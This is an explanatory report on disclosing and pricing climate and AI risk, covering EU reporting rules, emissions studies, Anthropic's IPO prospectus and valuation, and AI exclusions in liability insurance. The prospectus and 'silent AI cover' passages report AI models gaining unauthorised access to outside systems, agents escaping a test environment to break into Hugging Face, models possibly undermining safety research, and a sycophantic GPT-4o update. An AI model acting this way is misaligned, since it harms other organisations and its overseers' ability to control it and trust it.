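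### Europe's narrower rules

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires more than IFRS S2. Companies must report how climate change and other social and environmental matters affect their finances, and how their business affects people and the environment. Regulators call this double materiality. The first detailed standards appeared in July 2023, and critics complained that they were unclear and required too many items.

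In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the directive, and the final text passed a year later. The narrowed directive applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly turnover. This removes about 90% of the companies previously covered, according to BPMA's *EU Gives Final Approval For CSRD and CSDDD Simplification* (2026). Because these are the smaller companies, they should account for a much lower share of emissions.

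The Commission also shortened the standards but kept double materiality. The revised version has over 60% fewer compulsory items, and the Commission expects it to cut reporting costs by more than 30% per company (The Brussels Times, *EU slashes sustainability reporting requirements by 70% to ease business burdens*). It came into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years from 2027 (Mondaq, *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape*, 2026).

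### What reporting did to emissions and prices

The clearest evidence concerns emissions. Since 2013, listed companies in Britain have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, and their profit margins did not change significantly. Investors could already have added up the emissions of individual plants from the European carbon market's public register, so putting the total in the annual report seems to have made the difference. Britain also set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which makes the comparison less reliable for electricity companies.

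American power stations made cuts of a similar size, but some of their emissions only moved elsewhere. Since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency has required sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year to report their emissions. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power stations covered by the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% compared with those outside it. But companies that owned both kinds of power station shifted some emissions to the ones that did not have to report. The agency has since proposed to end most of this reporting.

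Investors also seem to use emissions figures. Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2008, when reporting was voluntary. Each additional thousand tonnes of yearly emissions was associated with a market value about $212,000 lower, or $212 per tonne. At a discount rate of 5%, that equals the present value of paying about $11 a year forever for each tonne of yearly emissions. Investors could plausibly have expected future carbon taxes of about that size.

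The same study found that the median company that published its emissions was worth about $2.3 billion more than a comparable company that did not. Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies some penalty for not disclosing, but this gap is far too large to be the effect of publishing one number. Companies that choose to publish are probably better run in other ways.

There is less evidence on sudden price falls, which were the subject of Carney's claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*, Krueger, Sautner and colleagues compared countries before and after they made environmental and social reporting compulsory. A 2021 version found that crashes in individual shares became less likely. The version published in 2024 concentrates on how easily investors can trade the shares, which improved most where governments required reports outright instead of letting companies comply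 or explain. This suggests that Britain and Brazil have given up some of the benefit. However, a crash in one company's shares differs from the market-wide repricing Carney feared, and no climate repricing on that scale has yet happened to test whether disclosure would soften it.

Voluntary reports were selective. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, trained a language model to recognise the task force's topics and ran it on the reports of companies that publicly supported the task force. The companies mostly reported the less important information. A company can, for example, describe its committees at length without revealing anything that would lower its share price. The companies said least about strategy and about metrics and targets, which investors most need to estimate a loss.

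### Cost, false precision and materiality

The SEC now argues that its climate rule would impose large costs for information that only some investors want. Much of the cost is fixed, so it matters most for small companies. A report costing $500,000 a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, but 1% at a company with sales of $50 million. Some companies might avoid the stock market to escape the rules, and investors would then know less about them than before. The usual reply is that investors already pay for the missing information by buying estimates from data vendors, which have the weaknesses that Aswani and colleagues found.

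Published numbers can also look more exact than they are. In October 2026 Florida's attorney general sued First Street, a company that scores homes from 1 to 10 for flood, fire and other risks. The suit alleges that faulty models exaggerate the risks and make homes harder to sell. The worry is reasonable whatever the court decides, because flood information does change what buyers pay. Scenario analysis has the same weakness, since a loss calculated to the nearest million may depend entirely on a hypothetical carbon tax. Publishing the assumptions and a range of results would help if readers look past the headline figure.

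The objection about materiality is more fundamental. Information is material if leaving it out could change an investor's decision, and American companies already have a general duty to report material risks. Critics therefore argue that a separate list for climate either repeats that duty or adds things investors don't need. Defenders reply that investors need consistent information, as Kathy Fallon of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, argued in AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). Under a general duty, managers decide what is material, and they have an incentive to decide that bad news isn't. A risk that builds slowly can also seem immaterial every year until it causes a large loss.

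The critics are right that the disclosure rules are too long. The European Union can remove 70% of the items in its standards and still promise high-quality reports, so many of those items can't have been very useful. The critics are less convincing about short lists of standard figures, because a single number in the annual report seems to have worked in Britain.

### A software company under the four headings

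Consider an ordinary borrower that sells customer-service software. It has revenue of $200 million a year, of which $140 million comes from customers who pay a fee for each employee using the software. Its profit before interest is $60 million, and it owes $500 million at 9%, so it pays $45 million a year in interest. AI could answer customers' questions without those employees. A report on its AI risks might contain these lines:

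| Heading | What the company reports | How far anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The board reviews competition from AI every quarter | An auditor can check the minutes, but not the quality of the board's judgement |
| Strategy | 70% of revenue depends on how many people customers employ | Exactly, from the billing records |
| Strategy | Losing 30% of paid users would cut profit to about $26 million | Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the chance of such a loss is a guess |
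| Strategy | The company spends $8 million a year on an AI model from one supplier | Exactly, though the supplier's future prices are unknown |
| Risk management | The company tests its AI product before each update and has $20 million of liability cover | An auditor can check the tests and the policy, but nobody knows the largest possible claim |
| Metrics | Customers providing 91% of revenue renewed their contracts | Exactly, but past renewals may say little about the next AI model |
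| Metrics | The AI product gave seriously wrong answers in 12 known cases | Only where somebody noticed, and only if companies agree on what counts as serious |
| Targets | Fees per user will fall to half of revenue by 2029 | Exactly, once the year is over |

The most useful figure for a lender is the share of paid users the company can lose before its profit no longer covers the interest. Combining these lines puts it at about 13%, assuming the company can cut expenses by a fifth of any lost revenue. Each 1% of paid users lost then reduces revenue by $1.4 million and profit by $1.12 million. Lenders who disagree completely about AI can use the same figure and supply their own estimates of how likely the loss is. Asking the company for that probability would mostly produce false precision.

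Displacement risk is thus partly measurable, and so are some of the other risks. A company's bill from its AI supplier gives an idea of its exposure to disappointment risk, because a supplier that stops attracting investors may have to raise its prices. To show its exposure to regulation, the company could report the share of its sales in uses that the law treats as high-risk. It would not need to report extinction risk, because that risk threatens every borrower equally and reporting it would not help a lender choose between them.

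Companies' exposure to AI would be harder to compare than their carbon emissions. The obvious counterpart to a tonne of emissions is the share of revenue from tasks that AI can do, but a new model could change that share overnight without the company doing anything. For the figures to be comparable, every company would have to test its products against the same model at about the same time, and repeat the test after major model releases.

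Many such borrowers are also private companies, which don't file annual reports with the SEC and fall outside the British listing rules. This borrower would be too small for the European directive as well, so its lenders would have to use the loan agreement to ask for the figures.

### Proposals for reporting AI risk

Few proposals for standard AI-risk disclosure exist, and none is binding. The closest counterpart to the task force's work is *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. It uses the same four headings, and its suggested disclosures include how much revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI and how companies' contracts divide liability. The main international and European sustainability standards have no topic specific to AI, but the draft notes that their general rules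 already require companies to report it where it is material. The draft lets companies choose their own metrics because many AI risks are hard to quantify. This is realistic, but it encourages the same selective reporting as in the early climate disclosures.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC tell companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose any board oversight of it, and report separately on how they use it, including material effects on their operations and customers. The committee approved the recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, answered that the existing rules are enough and that the agency should resist new requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce added that companies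 might set up pointless oversight bodies just to have something to report.

The recommendation has a larger gap for lenders because it concerns the AI a company uses itself, while the software company's main danger is the AI that its customers and competitors use. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) makes this criticism and gives the example of Reddit. Google's AI disrupted Reddit's business, and shareholders sued over claims that Reddit had played down the effects of AI.

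*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring companies to report when AI materially affects their operations, customers or finances, rather than when it meets technical thresholds. This would cover ordinary software companies as well as AI developers. Investors also get some comparable information from the AI Company Data Initiative, which surveys companies about how they govern AI and shares the answers (*Responsible AI in Practice*, 2026).

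Industry standards may give companies the first common figures to report. In July 2026 all 12 members of the ISSB agreed to revise its six standards for technology and communications companies, partly because of AI (ISSB, 2026). The board has only begun to prepare a draft, and the revision will not cover banks, law firms or other businesses that AI could disrupt.

In the meantime, companies decide for themselves what to say. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of American annual reports mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the passages were generic. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025) reviewed 25 technology companies and 25 others and found the information scattered across different reports, which made it hard to analyse.

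The SEC does police what companies choose to say. On 30 October 2026, after a week in which technology shares lost more than $1 trillion, its enforcement director warned that the agency would act against inaccurate AI disclosures, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus as the Limits of AI Bubble* (2026). Enforcement can deter false claims, but it also gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a statement that AI "may adversely affect our business" is much less likely to prove wrong than a specific figure such as a 13% threshold.

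## Anthropic's prospectus and the price of its shares

A listed company can often keep its annual warnings about AI vague, but a company selling shares to the public for the first time has strong legal reasons to disclose everything that could go wrong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did so at length in the autumn of 2026. It was the first developer of leading AI models to go public. It sought tens of billions of dollars from investors and warned them that its technology might endanger humanity.

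### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors, the section on what could hurt shareholders' investment, fill 93 of its 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

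In the most quoted passage of its prospectus, Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised", by people inside the company as well as by outside researchers and regulators, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

Other warnings describe things that have already happened. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, in the first of the 88 risk factors, Anthropic says its models have behaved in misaligned ways and taken harmful actions that nobody directed. Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond the assigned tasks. Claude does a growing share of the company's safety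 research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that misaligned models could undermine this work, and that it may become harder to measure how aligned they are.

The more ordinary risks are also large. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic warns that the dispute could deter customers. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. It must pay some of this money whether or not it needs the computers, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

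### What the law requires of a warning

The SEC requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky and to explain how each one affects the business. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. It does not have to say how likely each risk is, how much it could cost, or which risks matter most.

Lawyers favour long lists of risks because another page of warnings costs almost nothing compared with what an omission can cost. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. Damages can reach the full offer price, so in Anthropic's case the theoretical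 maximum is the $93.5 billion that buyers paid in the public offering.

Warnings can also protect a company whose forecasts turn out to be wrong. The classic case involves Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, whose backers said in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino earned too little, and bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might fail. A 1995 law gives listed companies similar protection for their forecasts, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the older court decisions.

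The protection is weaker if a company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook on these grounds. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. This may be why Anthropic's first risk factor describes what its models have done as well as what they may do.

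Investors learn very little from a warning that every company has reason to print. Suppose one AI developer in ten is dangerously careless. All the careless developers warn of catastrophe, and so do 95% of the careful ones, on their lawyers' advice. An investor who reads the warning should raise their estimate of the chance that this developer is careless from 10% to only 10.5%. The disclosure of the four intrusions is more informative, because a developer whose models had never broken into anything would not report them.

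Warnings about AI have become routine among ordinary listed companies too. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation. Because such warnings are so common, the mere presence of one does little to help an investor choose between companies.

### Was the prospectus candid?

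Mills calls the filing "unusually candid" and says no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings mean more in a prospectus because the company can be sued over what it says there. Earlier talk of existential risk, the site says, had done the company little harm and had even helped its brand. But the risk of a lawsuit comes mostly from leaving a warning out, since investors may sue over a disaster that Anthropic failed to mention but have no claim if it warns of one that never comes. Including a warning is therefore legally safer, whatever the managers believe.

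Frank warnings carry some legal risk. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that Anthropic expects that opponents could use its public statements about AI risks against it in court. Someone harmed by Claude could cite them to show that the company knew of the danger. Chakravorti's main criticism is that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits its risks to everyone else. Securities law requires nothing more, so he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement".

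Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He notes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He reads Anthropic as wanting to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus's treatment of extinction. The phrase "Concerns have been raised" gives no probability and leaves it unclear whether the managers share the concerns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Investors would learn much more from that estimate than from the prospectus's wording. The risk factors about the company's own models deserve the praise more, because the intrusions and the difficulty of measuring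 alignment are specific and embarrassing disclosures.

David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue that could affect society, not an ordinary technology risk. Mills reports that Anthropic admits in the prospectus that its models may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports Hsu's criticism. He describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic claims that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.

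### How much the sale raised

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors ordered about seven times the shares available, and the company raised both the number of shares and the price. It sold the shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

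The order book probably overstates demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more shares than they want. Japanese investors asked for $9.4 billion of shares and received $3 billion, as Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha report in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*.

Reports of how much the sale raised range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion, all of them correct, because they count different things. Anthropic's pricing notice (2026) covered 980 million shares and gave the banks an option to buy another 147 million, which they used in full. Seven suppliers and business partners also bought non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

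| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | 980 million shares at $83 |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus the banks' 147 million extra shares |
| $107.3 billion | 980 million shares, plus $26.0 billion from the private sale |
| $119.5 billion | All the shares in the public and private sales |
| $117.6 billion | The part of the $119.5 billion that went to Anthropic, before fees |

The last two totals differ because Anthropic's seven founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares, each receiving about $280 million. The public offering was the largest in history by either measure. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or about $86 billion including the extra shares its banks sold.

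Trading began on 19 November. The price rose as much as 39% above the offer price before closing 17% above it, at $97.17. The next day it dropped 9.1% to $88.30 as stocks fell steeply across the market, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*. That was still 6% above the offer price.

### When one company fails and when everything does

A simple formula shows how much the chance of ruin should matter to a share's price. If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate, its value is

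value = next year's payout / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly growth of the payouts. With a payout of $4 and a gap of four percentage points between r and g, a share is worth $100.

If there is also a 1% chance each year that this company alone fails and its shareholders lose everything, each expected payout is about 1% smaller relative to the one before. This has the same effect as slower growth. The gap widens to five points, and the share is worth 4 / 0.05, or $80, a fifth less than before. Investors who own many companies need no additional risk premium for this chance of failure.

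The size of the effect depends on the gap:

| Gap between r and g | 0.5% yearly chance of ruin | 1% yearly chance | 2% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20% lower | 33% lower | 50% lower |
| 4 points | 11% lower | 20% lower | 33% lower |
| 8 points | 6% lower | 11% lower | 20% lower |

Anthropic's growth won't be steady, and its payouts are years away. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the two banks that led the sale, don't expect it to generate more cash than it spends over a full year until 2030, according to Mascarenhas and colleagues. If shareholders receive nothing for the first four years, the company has to survive those years before it can pay them, which raises the 20% reduction to about 23%. Under the simple formula, if $1.5 trillion already allowed for a 1% yearly chance of ruin, Anthropic would be worth about $1.9 trillion without that risk.

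If the 1% chance is of a disaster that wipes out every asset, however, shares in a second company with the same payouts also fall from $100 to $80, so one Anthropic share still buys one share in the other company. Both are cheaper relative to things people can enjoy today, but investors have no new reason to prefer either. The two prices fall equally only because the companies pay out at the same times. A company with a gap of eight points, which earns more of its value sooner, would fall by 11%, making Anthropic about 10% cheaper relative to it.

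Amodei's 10% to 25% chance is about 0.5% to 1.4% a year if spread evenly over twenty years. An investor who believed him could therefore pay almost the same price for Anthropic, relative to other fast-growing companies, as an investor who thought extinction impossible. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's own securities, writing that its shares and bonds "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

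The less dramatic warnings should therefore affect Anthropic's relative price most. They cover risks such as losing a lawsuit, being shut out of government work or having to pay for computers the company can't use. Before the filing, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) similarly expected the offer price to include a risk premium for Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers, unless Anthropic presented a credible plan to use several after 2029.

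The difference in yield between Anthropic's debt and Treasuries gives a rough measure of the chance that the company alone fails, because extinction would make both worthless and so largely drops out of the difference. Mowshowitz put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%, which is about 3.4 percentage points above the ten-year Treasury yield in early December. If lenders would recover 40% after a default, that spread corresponds to a default rate of 5.7% a year. Lenders probably expect a much lower rate, because the spread includes a risk premium and companies with Anthropic's credit rating of BB+ have rarely defaulted at anything like 5.7% a year. The dates and maturities of the two yields also may not match.

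### Limited liability

Catastrophes that most people survive fall between these two cases. If an Anthropic model helped someone cause a deadly epidemic, courts might award damages far larger than the company's value, and Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover such a loss. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the $83 they paid for each share, and victims would have to bear whatever losses the company and its insurers couldn't cover.

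Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of causing $15 trillion of damage should therefore lower its value by about $15 billion, the same as a 1% chance of causing $1.5 trillion of damage. The share price can show that investors fear the company's ruin, but not how much damage they expect it to cause.

Limited liability can make a dangerous decision attractive to shareholders. Suppose releasing a new model had a 90% chance of raising Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and a 10% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. The release would raise the expected value of the shares to $1.8 trillion, although the expected damage would be $2 trillion. The share price would rise on the announcement if investors thought only about their own returns.

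Anthropic's corporate governance is meant to prevent releases that are profitable but dangerous. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, while the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors who expected these arrangements to stop such releases should have paid somewhat less for the shares.

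### What the buyers may have believed

After Anthropic published its warnings, investors were willing to pay more for its shares than it first asked. This is weak evidence that investors dismissed the warnings, because Anthropic had talked openly about catastrophic risk for years and the prospectus contained little news on the subject. An event study also cannot measure how the filing affected Anthropic's share price, because the shares did not trade until more than three weeks later.

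Buyers may also have thought the company was quite likely to fail. Suppose an investor wants a return of 12% a year and believes that Anthropic will be worth either $5 trillion or nothing in five years. The higher figure is about seven times the $685 billion of yearly revenue that Goldman's analysts forecast for 2030. At a price of $1.5 trillion, the investor would earn 12% a year on average if the chance of success were 53%, and so could reasonably buy despite a 47% chance of losing everything.

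Some buyers had reasons to own the shares that had little to do with what they thought Anthropic was worth. The seven companies in the private sale supplied more than a fifth of the money, and several of them sell chips or computing power that Anthropic will buy with it. Index funds, which copy a list of shares, must buy any company that joins the list. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell changed their rules in 2026 to admit large new companies faster, so Anthropic could enter the Nasdaq 100 and the Russell 1000 as early as December. The funds did not yet have to buy when the shares were priced, but other investors could buy first in the hope of selling to them later.

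Fund managers who choose their own shares feel some of the same pressure. If Anthropic joins an index and doubles in price, a manager who left it out will do worse than the index and may lose clients. Emmanuel Valavanis of the brokerage Forte Securities told The Business Times that investors with "no index considerations" could wait for the price to settle. Investors alarmed by the warnings could also hold off, but this would barely affect the price if others were willing to pay it.

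The public offering covered only about 6% of Anthropic's shares, so a fairly small group of optimists could set the price for the whole company. Similarly, coastal houses often go to the buyer least worried about flooding. Pessimists can in principle short a listed share, but newly listed shares are often hard to borrow while insiders who have agreed not to sell hold most of the stock.

If households had been using older AI shares as insurance against displacement, as in Chen's model, those shares should have fallen once Anthropic's became available. The Nasdaq index did drop 2.2% on Anthropic's first day of trading, but one day's prices aren't enough to tell whether this was the reason. Gina Martin Adams, chief market strategist at HB Wealth, suggested that some investors were selling other shares to pay for Anthropic's, and investors had also been nervous about AI for weeks.

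Option prices may eventually show whether investors fear that Anthropic in particular could collapse. If they do, puts that pay only after an 80% fall in its shares should cost more than similar puts on other volatile technology companies. But even those prices would largely leave out the chance of extinction.

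## Liability insurance and the AI exclusions of 2026

Liability insurance pays when a policyholder has to compensate somebody else. The premium should rise with the harm the policyholder is expected to do to others, up to the policy's limit. Premiums could therefore reflect AI risks that share prices don't, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. In 2026, however, many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from their policies instead of charging more to cover it.

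### Why insurers need independent losses

A premium covers expected claims, running costs and a charge for capital, the money the insurer's shareholders keep available in case claims are higher than expected.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. The expected cost is $10,000 per policy, or $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, there will be about 100 of them, plus or minus 10, and the insurer will very rarely see more than 130.

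Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and a defect in it would cause every claim at once. Each company still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the expected total is still $100 million. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

Sharing a model raises the premium because the insurer needs far more capital. Suppose the insurer must have a 99.5% chance of being able to pay all claims, as European rules require, and its shareholders want 8% a year on the capital they add to the premiums. If claims are independent, it needs about $126 million, most of which comes from the premiums, and a policy costs about $10,200 before running costs. With the shared model, it needs the full $10 billion, and a policy costs about $83,000. Few companies would pay that to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

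Real policies fall between these extremes. If n is the number of policies, p the chance of a claim and ρ the correlation between any two policies' claims, then

standard deviation of the number of claims = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation (ρ) | Claims from 10,000 policies | Claims from 1 million policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ± 10 | 10,000 ± 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 ± 100 | 10,000 ± 9,950 |
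| 1 | 100 ± 995 | 10,000 ± 99,500 |

If claims are independent, selling more policies makes the total number of claims more predictable. With a correlation between claims of only 0.01, the uncertainty in the total is as large as the expected number of claims, and selling a hundred times as many policies hardly reduces that ratio.

### How one failure could reach many policyholders

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the AI models that companies build on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, led the study. A change to one of the three suppliers' models can affect thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it a week later because many users found the model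 sycophantic.

Losses can also be correlated without a defect. If an appeals court makes companies liable for what their chatbots write, every insurer's expected claims rise on the same day. A new model that is good at finding security flaws could help criminals attack many insured companies in the same month. AI agents from different businesses might set off a chain of bad transactions, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices.

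Many software developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and AI companies often fix flaws within days. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss so far from a weakness common to all AI agents. But the table suggests these safeguards would have to be very good, because even a small remaining correlation between losses makes a large pool of policies risky.

### The three standard exclusions

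The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurance policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add one of three ISO exclusions for generative AI to their liability policies. The exclusions mainly concern commercial general liability insurance, which most businesses buy. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copying in advertisements. The table is based on Verisk's description of the forms, as reported by Carrier Management.

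| Form | What it removes | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | The same harms where generative AI played no part |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Bodily injury and property damage, even if generative AI caused them |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under the separate cover for products and finished work | Harm from products and finished work where generative AI played no part |

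If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured her, CG 40 47 would remove cover for her claim, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot falsely called a rival shop fraudulent, both forms would remove cover for the libel claim.

Many of AI's mistakes cost people money without injuring anyone or damaging property. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger. General liability insurance doesn't normally pay for this kind of loss, so these exclusions would have made no difference. Professional liability policies are more likely to cover it.

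The phrase "arising out of" could make the exclusions much wider than they look. If a builder used AI only for one cost estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim, a researcher at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage told Rosanes for *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. It applies to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include an ordinary fraud filter. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, policyholders can argue that courts should read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. No leading case has yet tested the AI exclusions.

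### Filing an exclusion and using it

Trades Coverage counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota.

The 2,369 records are counted state by state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states can add 40 to the total. A form "in force" is one that the insurer may attach to a policy, so the count doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same count, but its headline treats the records as policies. The count includes forms for umbrella, package and professional liability policies as well as general liability. It leaves out insurers that don't have to file their wording with the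 states, so it understates how many exclusions exist.

Insurers have good reasons to file forms they may never use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Approval can take months in some states, so an insurer files early and decides later which customers should get the exclusion. AIG, one of the large insurers that filed the ISO forms, adopts ISO's standard wording automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, so its filing is not evidence of its views on AI.

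About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's basic policy runs out. These policies also account for nearly 40% of the exclusions on every subject in the same data, so the AI figure doesn't show that insurers fear rare, enormous AI claims more than frequent small ones.

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. A Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms didn't know how many insurers were using them. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by the law firm Hunton, describes their use so far as limited. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than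 they are adding it. She may be right, but the filings can't confirm it.

Competition may limit the use of AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI while its rivals don't could lose profitable customers who hardly use AI.

### Silent AI cover

Most policies still don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. This is called silent AI cover. For example, a general liability policy might pay when a self-driving vehicle hits someone, and employment insurance might pay when an AI hiring tool discriminates.

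Silent cover can be broad, but buyers can't be sure of it. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack, because typical wording covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. The company that ran the agents would find it harder to claim, because professional liability policies generally require a wrongful act by the insured company, and it may be difficult to show what anyone there did wrong.

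Silent cover also hides the risk from insurers. If a chatbot's bad advice leads to an ordinary negligence claim, the insurer may record it as negligence and never learn that AI caused it. If such claims become common, premiums will eventually rise for careful and careless users of AI alike, so a company has little financial reason to test its chatbot.

### The AI policies on sale

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The insurer CFC has added AI wording to existing cyber and professional policies. Such policies let an insurer charge separately for AI risk and learn from the claims.

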